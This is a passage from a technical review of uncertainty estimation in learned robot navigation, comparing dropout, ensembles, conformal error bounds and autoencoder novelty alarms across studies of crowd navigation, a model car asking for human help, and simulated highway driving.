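The size of the rise in uncertainty did not reliably predict how much the uncertainty term helped. Dropped observations produced the second-highest uncertainty, but the uncertainty term did not reduce collisions. The robot without the term avoided the pedestrian about as well and only took longer to reach its goal. A recurrent network that misses one observation in five can still use the rest, so the data were unfamiliar but not especially dangerous. Sensor noise raised uncertainty the least, yet the uncertainty term did prevent collisions in that case.

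The result with the position hidden is harder to explain. Lütjens and colleagues attribute the reduction in collisions to higher uncertainty in the direction of the obstacle, which makes the robot steer the other way. But the sum of 2.41 is only 0.34 below the ceiling, slightly more than the gap that a single heading with no disagreement would produce. The networks must have disagreed about nearly every direction, as expected if they couldn't tell where the pedestrian was. Uncertainty that is high in every direction is a good reason to stop or call for help, but it offers little guidance on where to steer. The velocity may have partly indicated the pedestrian's direction, or the benefit may have come from a more general change in how the robot moved.

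### The uncooperative pedestrian

All four corruptions affected the sensor data, while the pedestrian behaved as in training, so none of them tested the danger that motivated the work, which was a pedestrian who behaves differently.

During training, the pedestrian followed a rule called reciprocal velocity obstacles, under which two agents on a collision course share the work of avoiding each other. A robot that trains with such partners can learn to rely on their cooperation. Lütjens and colleagues then tested the robot with agents that did not cooperate, and the uncertainty did not rise significantly, even though the method was meant to detect this kind of novelty.

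They offer two explanations. The uncooperative agents may not have been novel to the networks, though a person would call them novel. Cooperative pedestrians also walk in a straight line while they are still far away, so the networks had seen plenty of straight walking and may have generalised correctly from it. Alternatively, the situation may have been novel and dropout overconfident, as it had been in others' earlier work.

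The collision rate would be the most informative number for deciding between these two explanations. If the networks had generalised well, the low uncertainty estimate was right, and the robot should have avoided uncooperative agents as reliably as cooperative ones. If the networks were overconfident, the robot should have collided with uncooperative agents more often. Lütjens and colleagues report the uncertainty for this test but no collision rate.

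A higher collision rate would still not prove that dropout was at fault. In training, cooperative pedestrians approaching in a straight line usually swerved in time, so the networks learned to associate that approach with safety. An uncooperative pedestrian looks the same until they fail to swerve. Because the input is familiar, every network would confidently predict safety. A much larger ensemble would do the same, because its networks would also have no training data that would lead them to predict otherwise.

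One could check for this by training a separate network to tell cooperative from uncooperative agents using the same observations. If it succeeds several steps before a collision, the observations contained warning signs that the uncertainty estimate missed. If it succeeds only when it is too late to turn, the fault lies in the training data, and no measure of unfamiliarity could have helped. It would also help to separate the variance between the five networks from the variance across repeated passes through one network, because the two don't depend on dropout in the same way. If only the variance between networks rose, dropout's overconfidence would be the more likely cause.

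Networks that expect a pedestrian to step aside will predict low collision probabilities, and the variance of those probabilities may hide disagreement between the networks. Recomputing the spread on the logits, as Kahn and colleagues did, would show whether this is happening and would take almost no extra computation.

### Switching to a cautious policy

Lütjens and colleagues' method treats uncertainty as one of several costs. Uncertainty could instead trigger a change of controller, but Lütjens and colleagues argued against this in an earlier workshop version of their paper. They pointed out that it requires a safety controller that can handle pedestrians, and that a gradual handover may be dangerous. If the learned controller plans to pass a person on the left and the safety controller on the right, blending the two would steer the robot towards the person.

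In *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024) measured uncertainty in a robot's policy, a network that turns observations directly into a speed and a change of heading. The robot has no collision predictor. They drew 20 samples of the policy's output, either from one network with dropout or from 20 separately trained networks, and used the variance of the proposed actions as the model uncertainty. The dropout probability was 10% during training and 50% when estimating uncertainty. They also measured the spread in the layers that process the observations, before the policy chooses an action.

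Samples of a policy disagree when they propose different actions, which might only mean that passing on the left is as good as passing on the right, whereas disagreement between collision predictors concerns danger. Lütjens and colleagues chose a collision predictor partly because uncertainty about the best action combines uncertainty about several objectives. Flögel and colleagues object that a predicted collision probability can itself be unreliable and does not show whether the policy is uncertain about which action to take.

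They partly avoid the problem by not acting on uncertainty alone. The robot switches to ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance) when a person is close, the robot is not already moving away, and either uncertainty measure exceeds its threshold. ORCA is a hand-written rule from the same family as the one that guided Lütjens and colleagues' pedestrians. While following it, the robot treats everyone as one and a half times their actual size.

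The policy trained with one person, who swapped places with the robot. In the tests, Flögel and colleagues added noise to the observations or to the robot's actions, made people walk up to eight times faster, or put more people in the scene. The table gives the share of collisions that the switch prevented, compared with the same policy without the switch.

| Change | Prevented with dropout | Prevented with the ensemble |
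|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations | 100% | 79% |
| Noisy actions | 6% | 0% |
| Faster people | 56% | 16% |
| More people | 81% | 59% |

Both methods failed when actions were noisy, probably because the noise also distorts the cautious controller's commands. When people moved faster, the ensemble's uncertainty about heading did not rise, while the dropout estimate grew by a quarter of its original value for each added multiple of normal walking speed. This complicates the second explanation for the earlier miss, in which Lütjens and colleagues suspected dropout, because here the ensemble failed to respond to a change in how people moved.

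This comparison is not enough to conclude that dropout is better in general. The network was trained with only a tenth of its units switched off, so switching off half of them afterwards deliberately inflates the spread, and Flögel and colleagues note that the result depends on choosing this rate well. Their 20 ensemble members had also all trained on the same very simple encounter, so they were unlikely to differ much.

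In the first version of the paper, from September 2024, Flögel and colleagues tested the policy among several people whose paths crossed in a circle. Collisions ended 32 of 100 runs without the switch and none with it, and every run with the switch reached the goal. Zero collisions in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the uncertainty estimate, because Flögel and colleagues did not test a robot that switched to ORCA whenever a person came close, whatever the uncertainty. Such a robot might have avoided many of the same collisions. This test would serve the same purpose as Kahn and colleagues' comparison with constant caution. Flögel and colleagues also set the thresholds by studying how the estimates responded to these same kinds of disturbance, which they acknowledge is a drawback. The robot's response to unanticipated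 kinds of disturbance remains untested.

Dropout also reduced collisions when it wasn't used to estimate uncertainty. In one comparison, Flögel and colleagues trained and tested policies in the same kind of scene, with crossing paths. Policies trained with their modified learning algorithm had collisions in 8.7% of runs without dropout and 0.8% with it. Some of the apparent benefit of estimating uncertainty may therefore come from a better-trained policy.

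### Measuring errors in predicted paths

More recent work on crowds often measures prediction error instead. Many robots predict where each person will be over the next few steps, and can soon compare those predictions with the person's actual positions. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these errors to draw a circle around each predicted position, large enough to contain the person's true position about 90% of the time.

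The technique is adaptive conformal inference. At each step, the robot compares a person's actual position with its earlier prediction and adjusts the radius r:

- if the person was outside the circle, r grows by 0.9γ;
- if the person was inside, r shrinks by 0.1γ.

The radius settles when 10% of the positions fall outside the circle, because growth and shrinkage then cancel out. The step size γ controls how fast the circle adapts. With γ = 0.1 metres, each position outside the circle adds 9 centimetres to the radius, and each position inside removes 1 centimetre. Yao and colleagues ran three versions in parallel, with γ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 metres, and favoured whichever had recently performed best.

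The method responds to both data noise and model uncertainty, without distinguishing them, once they have caused errors. It uses no ensemble or dropout. Relying on observed errors makes it less easily misled than a measure of disagreement between networks, which can all be wrong in the same way, but it also means the method reacts late. If someone suddenly walks differently and the errors grow by half a metre, a circle with γ = 0.1 needs six steps to catch up.

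Yao and colleagues gave the policy the circles' radii as part of its input and trained it with a limit on how far the robot may intrude into the circles over a run. They tested it in a simulated area 12 metres square with 20 people who did not make way for the robot. They then ran three tests with different crowds. In one, a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. In another, the people followed a different walking rule with gentler turns. In the third, they moved in tight groups. The table shows the share of runs with a collision.

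| Crowd | Policy without circles | Radii as input only | Radii as input and limit on intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 7.3% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Some people rushing | 25.8% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| Different walking rule | 4.3% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Groups | 28.9% | 16.9% | 5.7% |

Giving the policy the radii helped a little, except with groups, where it helped a lot. The limit on intrusion accounts for most of the remaining improvement. The comparison doesn't include a policy with the same limit but fixed-size circles, so some of the gain may come from training the robot to keep its distance regardless of uncertainty. The caution also made successful runs in the training crowd longer, at 17.5 seconds on average, compared with 12.9 for the policy without circles. The different walking rule produced fewer collisions than the training crowd, which shows that an unfamiliar situation can be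 easier than a familiar one.

Yao and colleagues trained a second set of policies, with the same circles and the same limit, among people who avoided the robot. These policies collided in 0.9% of runs with such people and in 49.5% of runs with people who ignored the robot.

This result makes Lütjens and colleagues' first explanation less reassuring. The change from cooperative to uncooperative people may be hard for a network to detect, but it can raise the collision rate from about 1% to about half of all runs. The policy and the crowd were different from theirs, so we can't infer how often their robot would have collided. The result still shows that a robot can depend heavily on other people's cooperation, and that an uncertainty estimate may not compensate when they don't cooperate.

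The conformal circles probably failed here for a separate reason. They measure how well the robot can predict where a person will be, and someone who keeps walking regardless of the robot can be easier to predict than someone who swerves, so the circle around them may stay small. The mistake was in the policy's behavior, which relied on people opening a gap, and prediction errors do not reveal that mistake until it is too late. This explanation is a conjecture, because Yao and colleagues do not report the size of the circles in this test.

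Changing the training worked much better. Policies trained with people who ignored the robot learned to do all of the avoiding themselves. They collided in 2.9% of runs with such people and in only 0.1% with people who avoided the robot. The same simulations also cast doubt on ORCA as a cautious fallback. It relies on others to do part of the avoiding, and it collided in 27.5% of runs with people who ignored the robot. Flögel and colleagues' larger safety radius might reduce that figure, but none of these experiments tested it with such people.

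### Harder crowds

Li, Guo and Li retested Yao and colleagues' method with three new crowds in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (October 2026). In one, 11 or 12 people cross the robot's path at about 1.8 m/s. In another, people stream in from both sides and merge. In the third, three quarters of the people speed up partway through the run, from 0.8 to 1.8 times their normal pace. The method had collisions in 2.7% of runs with the familiar crowd and in 20% to 30% with the new ones. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable for a robot with a top speed of about 1 m/s.

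The circles should have contained 90% of people's actual positions, but one step ahead they contained only 77% in the crossing crowd and 83% in the merging one. In the crossing crowd, coverage fell from 88% at step 10 to 52% at step 40, even though the average circle grew from 0.1 to 1.1 square metres. By step 80, the average circle had grown to 2.1 square metres and coverage had recovered to 91%. At four steps a second, the six-step delay calculated above lasts 1.5 seconds, in which someone walking at 1.8 m/s covers 2.7 metres.

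Li and colleagues replaced the circles with ellipses, because prediction errors tend to be larger in some directions than in others, and a circle that covers the largest errors blocks a lot of free space. They also changed the training so that the penalty depends on the average cost of the worst 5% of runs rather than of all runs.

| Crowd | Yao and colleagues' method | Circles, new training | Ellipses, new training |
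|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 26.8% | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Merging | 19.9% | 15.2% | 13.3% |
| Speeding up | 30.1% | 25.1% | 24.3% |

The ellipses helped most when people were crossing and hardly at all when people sped up. They also covered more of the actual positions, though their area was 60% smaller on average. Even so, between an eighth and a quarter of the runs in these crowds ended in a collision.

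Error bounds can also grow too large. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared several conformal methods in simulations of a robot crossing a crowd. One method required the planner to stay outside the error bounds at all times. When the crowd's behaviour differed from the predictions, the bounds repeatedly grew without limit and left the planner with no permitted path. With eight people walking in different directions, the robot using this method reached its goal in time in only 20% of runs.

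The paper's own method lets the planner propose a path that may enter the bounds, then checks that path separately. If the path comes too close to anyone's predicted position, the robot checks a set of alternatives, such as slowing or braking while turning, and brakes in a straight line if none of them passes. In the same crowd, this robot always reached its goal and took about half as long as the overcautious robot. It came too close to someone in two of its ten runs, compared with one in ten for the overcautious robot. That difference is too small to be meaningful with so few runs, but the comparison gives no evidence that the check made the robot safer.

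Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how often their robot can come too close to people in the long run. The limit is the sum of the error rate chosen in advance, the share of moments when the robot has lost track of somebody, and the share when no movement passes the check. The last share can become large when a dense crowd closes in from several sides, so the guarantee is weakest in the conditions where it is most needed.

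## A model car driving in an unfamiliar building

McAllister and colleagues (2018) measured how many of a model car's crashes would have come without a warning, which a collision rate doesn't show. They trained collision predictors on the car's drives through one building and tested them on drives through another. For each recorded crash, they checked whether the car would have asked a person for help beforehand. A car that used a bootstrapped ensemble and drove itself 90% of the time would have failed to ask before about 35 of every 100 crashes. Redrawing unfamiliar images as familiar ones before making the prediction helped in most comparisons, but not when the car drove itself 90% of the time.

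### When the car asks for help

The predictor receives a camera image of 64 by 36 pixels and the next 16 steering commands. For each of the next 16 time steps, it predicts whether the car will collide. McAllister and colleagues drew 100 such predictions for every image and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the predicted time to collision. The car asks for help when

μ − βσ < 2 seconds.

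This rule is pessimistic in the same way as Kahn and colleagues' risk-averse estimate, with β in place of λ, but it triggers a request for help instead of lowering the speed. The car requests help when β exceeds (μ − 2)/σ. If the predictor gives a crash in 4 seconds with a standard deviation of 1, the car requests help at any β above 2. If it predicts one in 6 seconds with a standard deviation of 4, any β above 1 is enough, so the more distant but less certain crash triggers a request at a lower β.

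A larger β makes the car safer but less autonomous. McAllister and colleagues varied β over a wide range and recorded the share of crashes that the requests would have averted at each level of autonomy. They measured autonomy as the share of time the car drove without help. Like the AUROC, this method allows comparisons without fixing a threshold.

They compared a bootstrapped ensemble with two methods that vary a single network. Concrete dropout learns how often to switch units off. Bayes by Backprop learns a mean and a spread for every weight and draws new weights for each pass. The fourth predictor was a plain network with no spread, for which the rule was μ − β < 2. This rule makes the car ask earlier everywhere by the same number of seconds, much like the constant caution that Kahn and colleagues used as a control.

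### Redrawing a strange image as several familiar ones

The networks in an ensemble can all be wrong in the same way about an unfamiliar image, so McAllister and colleagues first translate the image into one like those in the predictor's training data. Several translations may be plausible, so they use many and measure how much the predictions differ between them.

The translator is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress images and reconstruct them. The encoder turns an image x into a code z of 32 numbers, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. The encoder doesn't output a single code. It outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each of the 32 numbers, and the code is a random draw from that distribution. Training maximises

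average of ln p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x), N(0, 1)).

The first term is higher when the decoder reproduces the image well. The second penalises codes whose distribution q departs from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each number in the code, with mean m and standard deviation s, the penalty is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). When m = 0, fixing the number precisely at s = 0.1 gives a penalty of 1.8, while leaving it at s = 1 gives none. The encoder therefore stores only details that improve the reconstruction term by more than they add to the penalty. If every wall in the training building is white, storing wall colour brings no benefit, because the decoder can draw white walls without it.

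When the car meets a new image, the method works as follows:

1. The encoder converts the image into means and standard deviations for the 32 numbers.
2. The program draws several codes from this distribution.
3. The decoder turns each code into an image that resembles the training building.
4. The collision predictor processes each redrawn image with the planned steering commands, using a randomly drawn network or set of weights.
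5. The mean and standard deviation of all the resulting predictions go into the rule for requesting help.

The variance of these predictions has two parts. The first is the average variance between the networks' predictions for the same redrawn image, which an ordinary ensemble already measures. The second is how much the networks' average prediction varies from one redrawn image to another. This second part exists even with only one network, so redrawing also gives the plain predictor an uncertainty estimate.

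A new wall colour should matter less than a new obstacle because only differences between the redrawn images that change the predicted time to collision add to the spread. As an invented example, suppose the car enters a corridor with green walls. The redrawn images might show white, grey or beige walls, but the corridor keeps the same shape, and the predicted times to collision are 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 seconds. The mean is 5.0 and the standard deviation is 0.07, so with β = 1 the car continues. Then a traffic cone appears, which the decoder has never learned to draw. Two redrawn images show a piece of furniture in its place and two show empty floor, and the predicted times are 1.5, 2.0, 6.0 and 6.5 seconds. The mean is 4.0 and the standard deviation is 2.3, so the rule gives 4.0 − 2.3 = 1.7 seconds, and the car asks for help.

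The method fails if all the redrawn images leave out the cone, because the predictions then all indicate a clear path. This can happen because the autoencoder learns to reproduce pixels, not to preserve obstacles. It compresses 6,912 colour values into 32 numbers, and a thin table leg affects few of the colour values. Another weakness, which McAllister and colleagues acknowledge, is that the encoder is itself a neural network and may respond unpredictably to unfamiliar images. They tested the method only by experiment and offer no guarantee that it responds correctly.

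### New textures and traffic cones in simulation

In the first test, a simulated car collected data in three environments and then drove in a fourth that differed only in the textures on its walls and floor. Each of the three environments provided 30,000 separate motions, each made up of 16 steering commands. Redrawing improved the trade-off between crashes averted and autonomy for every predictor, including the plain network. An alarm based only on how unusual the image was did far worse than any of the predictors.

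In the second test, the car drove among the fixed set of objects it had trained with, plus orange and white traffic cones that were not in its training. A new obstacle in the car's path should affect the predictor's output. Redrawing helped each predictor again, at least at the higher levels of autonomy. In one illustrated drive, collision uncertainty was low in the training environment and rose when a cone came into view.

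Passing both tests is better evidence than passing one that the estimate responds to the parts of the image that affect collisions, because a method could pass the first by ignoring everything unfamiliar and the second by warning about everything unfamiliar. However, the texture test kept the geometry of the training environments, which is an easy case for a method that assumes familiar and unfamiliar scenes have the same underlying structure.

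### The real car in another building

The real buildings differed in geometry as well as appearance, with halls of different widths and floors that were carpeted or reflective. McAllister and colleagues trained on 53,018 motions from one building and tested on 29,138 from another. The table gives the results without redrawing.

| Method | Crashes averted at 90% autonomy | Missed per 100 | Crashes averted at 50% autonomy | Missed per 100 |
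|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 65.2% | 35 | 89.6% | 10 |
| Concrete dropout | 56.8% | 43 | 82.0% | 18 |
| Plain network | 50.7% | 49 | 85.3% | 15 |
| Image novelty alone | 7.6% | 92 | 23.6% | 76 |

At 90% autonomy, the ensemble missed 14 or 15 fewer crashes per hundred than the plain network. It also averted slightly more crashes at 80% autonomy (75.3%) than the plain network did at 70% (73.9%), so its uncertainty estimate allowed more than ten percentage points of additional autonomy at the same rate of averted crashes. Reducing missed crashes from 35 to 10 per hundred still required a person to take control half of the time.

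Dropout beat the plain network at 90% autonomy but missed more crashes at 50%, where asking for help earlier everywhere worked better. The same happened in the training building, where lowering autonomy from 90% to 50% raised the share of crashes averted from 88.7% to 100% for the plain network, but only from 91.1% to 95.3% for dropout. In roughly one crash in twenty, the predicted collision time seems to have been late, with so little spread that even a large β didn't trigger a request for help.

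The ensemble helped more in the new building than in the training building, as intended. In the training building, at 90% autonomy, the ensemble missed 7.5 crashes per hundred and the plain network missed 11.3, a difference of about 4. In the new building the difference was 14.5. The ensemble's misses still rose from about 8 to 35 per hundred, though not all of that rise is due to the new building. The figures for the training building come from data the networks had trained on, and networks usually do somewhat worse on any new data, even from the same place.

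Redrawing the images changed the number of missed crashes as follows. A minus sign means fewer misses per hundred.

| Method | 50% autonomy | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | −1.8 | −1.6 | −1.3 | −1.3 | +1.2 |
| Concrete dropout | −6.9 | −6.0 | −4.2 | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| Bayes by Backprop | −5.9 | −5.4 | −3.0 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| Plain network | −2.2 | −1.8 | −2.2 | −1.9 | −0.1 |

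Redrawing helped in 17 of the 20 comparisons. It helped most for the two methods that vary a single network, when the car requested help often. This fits the idea that redrawing adds spread where these methods produce too little. In the training building, at 50% autonomy, redrawing raised the share of crashes averted with dropout from 95.3% to 100%. The ensemble had less room to improve because its networks' predictions already differed in more useful ways.

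At 90% autonomy, redrawing no longer helped, and the ensemble without it had the best result. This weakens the case for the method, because a robot that needs help a tenth of the time is far more practical than one that needs it half the time. In the test with cones, by contrast, redrawing helped at high autonomy. One possible reason for the poor result is that redrawing blurs the image, which makes it harder for the car to pick out the most dangerous moments when it can make only a few requests for help. The plain network's results in the training building support this explanation. The images there were already familiar, so redrawing had nothing to translate, and it raised the network's misses at 90% autonomy from 11.3 to 14.0 per hundred.

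The smallest differences in the table may be due to chance, but the larger gains for dropout and Bayes by Backprop are more convincing. McAllister and colleagues report neither error margins nor the number of crashes in the test set. If there were 1,000 crashes, random variation would typically move a share of 65% by about 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the ensemble's gain or loss at most levels of autonomy. The methods were tested on the same crashes, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise, but retraining the networks would add further variation.

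### Why image novelty did worse than chance

The image-novelty alarm used the same autoencoder but no collision prediction. It signaled for help when the image was improbable under the autoencoder, which roughly means that the decoder reproduced it poorly. Signaling for help at random half of the time would avert about half of the crashes, but the novelty alarm averted 23.6%. At 90% autonomy, it averted 7.6%, compared with about 10% for random signals.

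The images that preceded crashes must have tended to look more ordinary than the rest, because an irrelevant signal should do about as well as chance, and this one did worse. The alarm did even worse in the training building, where it averted 18.3% of crashes at 50% autonomy, so the unfamiliar building can't be the cause. By a rough calculation, a car that instead asked for help at the more ordinary half of the images would have averted about 76% of crashes in the new building.

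The most likely explanation is that when the car is about to hit a wall, the wall fills most of its view. A blank wall is easier to reconstruct than a long corridor with doors, lamps and reflections, even when the corridor is safe to drive through. McAllister and colleagues don't give this explanation, but a later experiment supports it. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) compared failure alarms for a robot that learned to navigate by copying human driving. Alarms based on reconstruction had trouble detecting blocked paths with few visual features, and one of them also reacted to fine visual detail irrelevant to the robot's path.

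The alarm also detected the new building poorly, because the novelty scores of images from the two buildings overlapped considerably. McAllister and colleagues tried combining the scores with the plain network's predicted time to collision. In the training building, the best combined rules did almost exactly as well as the plain network alone. In the new building, they averted only 35.5% of crashes at 80% autonomy, compared with 64.9% for the plain network. At 90% autonomy, they averted 7.6%, compared with 50.7%. The novelty score probably led the rules to use most of their requests on images that looked strange but were safe.

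### A robot that switches to a cautious rule

McAllister and colleagues included the novelty alarm because an earlier robot had relied on one. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, doubted that ensembles, bootstrapping and dropout would give accurate uncertainty estimates for inputs very unlike the training data, so they used a separate autoencoder to recognise such inputs. Their robot followed a neural network unless the autoencoder classed an image as novel, in which case it reverted to a safe rule that did not depend on the network's training.

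*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) reports that the robot was a model race car driving through a hallway. The autoencoder trained on the same images as the collision-avoidance network. The error for each new image was the average squared difference between its pixels and those of the autoencoder's reconstruction. The image counted as novel if this error was higher than for 99% of the training images. Even in familiar surroundings, about one image in a hundred would therefore trigger the cautious rule, or one every ten seconds on average at ten images a second.

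In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than one that always followed the cautious rule. A needless alarm therefore slows the robot by a third for as long as the alarm lasts. If the alarm covered half of the distance, the robot would still be 20% faster than the one that was always cautious. Needless alarms are a bigger problem for McAllister and colleagues' car, because each one takes up a person's time.

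The cautious rule also lets the robot collect training data safely in new places. Richter's 2017 thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, combined the novelty alarm with automatic labelling of the robot's own data. The robot could start without any training, drive cautiously everywhere, and speed up in each type of environment as it became familiar. Because the robot keeps moving through unfamiliar surroundings instead of avoiding them, it doesn't have the problem that may have kept Kahn and colleagues' drone slow.

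The poor result for image novelty does not directly test Richter and Roy's design, which used novelty detection only to determine when to rely on the network. The network still had to avoid obstacles in familiar surroundings. McAllister and colleagues' version had no collision prediction, so it was bound to miss crashes in scenes that looked ordinary. The combined rule is closer to the original design, so its failure is stronger evidence against that design. But the combined rule called a person instead of switching to cautious driving, and it could do so for only a limited share of the time. Richter and Roy's robot could have followed its cautious rule throughout the new building.

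Their design still depends on the autoencoder failing to reconstruct novel images, and later tests showed that it doesn't always fail. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, repeated one of Richter and Roy's demonstrations, and their autoencoder, trained on handwritten digits, classed all 100 images of letters as novel. But when they trained it without the digits 2, 3 and 5, it classed 83 of 100 images of those digits as familiar, presumably because it could reconstruct them from strokes it had learned from other digits. An unfamiliar obstacle made of familiar-looking shapes might also be classed as familiar.

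Rausch and colleagues reduced the misses from 83 to 8 by changing the autoencoder's structure, including narrowing its middle layer to seven units. They eliminated the remaining misses by running both the original and the reconstruction through the digit classifier and raising an alarm when the two results differed. Like McAllister and colleagues' method, this check evaluates a reconstruction by its effect on the task instead of its pixels. It also raised false alarms on familiar digits from 8% to 20%.

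Chen and colleagues found the opposite problem in images of real roads. The autoencoder reconstructed even familiar scenes so poorly that it had trouble separating them from novel ones. Pixel error is also a crude measure of difference. In one example, adding random noise to an image gave an error of 91.7, and brightening it gave 90.6. A measure that compares local structure gave similarity scores of 0.64 and 0.98, where 1 means identical. Chen and colleagues therefore used the steering network to pick out the parts of each image that influenced its output, then trained the autoencoder on those parts with the structural measure. After training on road images, the autoencoder classed all 500 test images from an indoor model track as novel. However, telling a road from an indoor track is much easier than recognising danger on a road, and the experiment didn't measure whether the alarms came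 before crashes.

Wang and colleagues provide a more relevant comparison, using 180 recorded ten-second drives. Half contained a failure near the end, either a blacked-out camera, a blocked path or an obstacle that suddenly appeared close by. Using the same autoencoder, they compared an alarm based on reconstruction error with one based on how far the compressed code departed from the standard bell curve. The second was better at detecting failures and at locating them in the image. The best results came from measuring the code inside a navigation network trained to output actions, because that code had to include what mattered for driving. Much of the weakness of image novelty thus seems to come from comparing pixels rather than from detecting unfamiliar input.

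### Recorded drives and perfect rescues

McAllister and colleagues scored every method on the same recorded motions, so no method could get easier obstacles by luck. They could also test nearly 30,000 motions without crashing the car again. But in a recording, the predictor doesn't influence where the car goes.

A random controller steered the simulated car. Such a car often drives into obstacles in plain view, which a working planner would avoid without help. A car steered by a planner would probably crash less often in total, but a larger share of its crashes might come without a request for help, because planners tend to pick movements whose risk the predictor underestimates. The same concern applies to the real car's data to the extent that its steering didn't depend on the predictors under test. McAllister and colleagues also assumed that the planned commands always resemble those in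 the training data. This is reasonable when the same controller produces both the planned and the training commands, but a planner might often choose command sequences that were rare in training.

The car's crash rate may also have differed between buildings. If a fifth of the moments in a log come just before a crash, a car that can ask for help only a tenth of the time can cover at most half of them, even with perfect predictions. McAllister and colleagues describe the time without autonomy as the share of time in which the car asks for help, but they also compare it to a false-alarm rate, which would not have this limit. Without the number of crashes in each building, it is hard to tell how much of the drop in the new building came from worse predictions.

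The most favourable assumption is that every request for help prevents the crash. A request made just before impact then counts as much as one made two seconds earlier, although a person would have little chance of responding to the later one in time. At 90% autonomy, the car needs help for six minutes of every hour. If each takeover lasts ten seconds, the person has to take over 36 times an hour and be ready within about two seconds each time.

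Tests on moving robots show that detecting a danger does not always let the robot avoid it. In *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) ran a novelty detector on a Duckiebot, a small, low-cost robot car. Duckietown (2025), the project behind the robot, reports an 87.5% success rate for the robot's emergency stops. In Wang and colleagues' trials with a four-legged robot, obstacles suddenly appeared close by in 20 runs, and the robot detected 18 of them. It recovered in 17 of those 18 cases when it used the obstacle's location to choose its response, but in only 11 of 18 when it chose at random.

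These rates don't carry over directly to a person taking control of a model car, and the Duckiebot's failures may include missed detections as well as late braking. As an illustration, suppose 87.5% of requests succeed. At 90% autonomy, the ensemble would then avert 57% of crashes instead of 65.2%, and the crashes it fails to avert would rise from 35 to 43 per hundred. At 50% autonomy, they would rise from about 10 to 22 per hundred.

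## Simulated driving on highways and at intersections

In three studies from Gothenburg, the vehicle took a preset cautious action, usually hard braking, instead of requesting help as the model car did. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained an ensemble to drive a simulated truck on a highway (*Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*). Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) applied the method to crossing traffic (*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*). Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) revised the method and tested it with faster cars (*Ensemble Quantile Networks*).

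These networks estimate the value of each driving action, not the probability of a collision. An action's value is the total reward the vehicle can expect after taking it, including a penalty for any collision. If the networks disagree too much about an action's value, the vehicle is not allowed to take that action. At intersections, this rule prevented every collision in the familiar test runs and most collisions in runs with unusually fast traffic.

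### Values instead of collision probabilities

On the highway, the truck receives a reward each second, which rises with its speed to 1 at the top speed of 25 m/s. A collision subtracts 10 and ends the run. Driving too close to another vehicle or forcing one to brake hard also subtracts 10, and each lane change subtracts 1. The value Q(s, a) of action a in situation s is the expected sum of later rewards if the truck takes a now and the best actions afterwards. A reward k seconds ahead is multiplied by 0.99^k, so driving at top speed forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. When the truck is about to crash, the value is roughly −10. Most of the loss in value from a crash is therefore future reward that the truck no longer receives.

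Training moves each estimate towards

r + 0.99 × (highest estimated value in the next situation),

where r is the reward just received. A collision predictor learns from recorded crashes, but these networks learn partly from their own estimates of what comes next. If a network's estimates for some later situation are still far off, the error passes back to the actions that lead there.

Disagreement about values is also less specific than disagreement about collisions. Two networks may both predict a safe road but give different values because they predict different delays for the truck behind a slow car.

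### Ten networks, each with a fixed random prior

Hoel and colleagues used ten networks. Each new experience has a 50% chance of entering each network's training data, so the networks learn from different subsets. In each training run, one randomly chosen network drives the truck. If that network overrates an untried manoeuvre, the truck tries it and the network learns from the result. This provides the exploration that Kahn and colleagues' drone may have lacked. The limit on disagreement between the networks applies only after training, so it doesn't make the early crashes less severe.

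To each network they added a randomized prior function, a technique that Osband and colleagues had introduced in 2018 to improve exploration. The prior is a second network of the same design, with random weights that never change. The value from ensemble member k is

Q_k = f_k + βp_k,

where f_k is the part that learns, p_k is the fixed prior and β sets the prior's weight. Training adjusts f_k until the sum fits the data, so f_k has to learn to cancel the prior. In situations that rarely occur in training, it has had little opportunity to do so, and the random differences between the priors remain in the total.

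The following invented example has three networks and one action, whose true value in the familiar situation is 80.

| Network | Familiar: learned part + prior | Value | Strange: learned part + prior | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 + 15 | 80 | 66 − 20 | 46 |
| B | 90 − 10 | 80 | 88 + 5 | 93 |
| C | 75 + 5 | 80 | 76 + 10 | 86 |

In the unfamiliar situation, the learned parts still make roughly the same corrections that worked in the familiar one, but the priors have changed. The mean is 75 and the standard deviation is 21.

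This addresses a weakness of ordinary ensembles, whose members can all give the same wrong answer in situations unlike the training data. The prior's weight has to suit the size of the rewards. In the 2021 tests, Hoel and colleagues found that a low weight left too little spread to identify unfamiliar traffic, while a high weight made it hard for the learned part to cancel the prior. Using too few networks also made the estimate less accurate.

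A prior can help only when the input differs from the training data. In Lütjens and colleagues' work, an uncooperative pedestrian looked like a cooperative one until it was too late to turn. For such an input, the learned parts of the networks would cancel the priors as usual, and the networks' predictions would agree.

### The threshold and the fallback action

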